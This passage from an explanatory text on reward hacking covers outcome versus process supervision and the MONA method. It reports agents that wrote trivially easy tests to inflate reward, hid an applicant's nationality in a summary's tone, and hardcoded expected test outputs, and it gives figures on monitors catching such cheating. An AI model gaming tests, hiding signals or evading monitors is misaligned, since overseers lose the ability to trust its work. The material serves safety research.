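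This is weaker evidence against DeepSeek's choice than it appears, because the 2022 models went through at most five rounds of training and so had far less opportunity to exploit the grader than R1-Zero would have had in 10,400 steps. Uesato and colleagues also caution that mathematics may be a favourable case for outcome training, because a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. They expect outcome training to do worse where bad behaviour helps produce a good result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting satisfaction.

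Grading steps can also help with exploration. Clay and colleagues built a step-by-step reward for a single AIME problem. A language model gave partial credit for any of five correct parts of the solution. Like their letter-by-letter reward for the film line, this required knowing the solution in advance.

### Cutting the link between steps

An agent that helps write its own tests can leave gaps in them and later exploit those gaps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but not how thoroughly they covered the problem.

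Suppose an agent earns the full 1 point for correctness whether it writes thorough tests or very easy ones. Its code then passes 60 percent of the thorough tests, for a total of 1.6, or all of the easy ones, for a total of 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the later reward to the earlier choice of tests, so the agent learns to write easy ones. In the experiment, it learned to write tests that all had the same correct output. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

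MONA stops the later reward from reaching the earlier step. Each step earns only

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. In the example, easy and thorough tests now earn the same 1 point, so the agent has no reason to prefer easy ones. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests and higher on the separate ones, with ten training runs per method. This result depends on an unusual setup, since the researchers had to tell the model to act as a bad programmer to leave it room for improvement.

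MONA deliberately gives up the long-range credit assignment that agents need for Skiing or Key-to-Door. An agent trained this way won't learn plans that its overseer fails to understand, whether they are harmful or brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that such an agent could have found AlphaGo's move 37, which at first baffled expert Go players.

In MONA, approval must also be based on a judgement made before the results are known. In a second task, the agent had to remove an applicant's nationality from a loan application before deciding on the loan. When the researchers instead based approval on the later decisions of a fixed copy of the model, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summary. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step exploits, such as writing the expected test results directly into the code.

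Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome rewards where a reliable and complete check exists, and process supervision elsewhere. Coding falls between these cases because tests can be reliable for the behaviour they cover but seldom cover everything. Process supervision is not an easy substitute, since its graders also miss things. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, language models monitoring the agents' work caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. Farquhar and colleagues still advise developers of current systems to improve monitoring before resorting to MONA. They also warn against using a monitor's verdict as a reward, because a capable agent may then learn to cheat without being detected.
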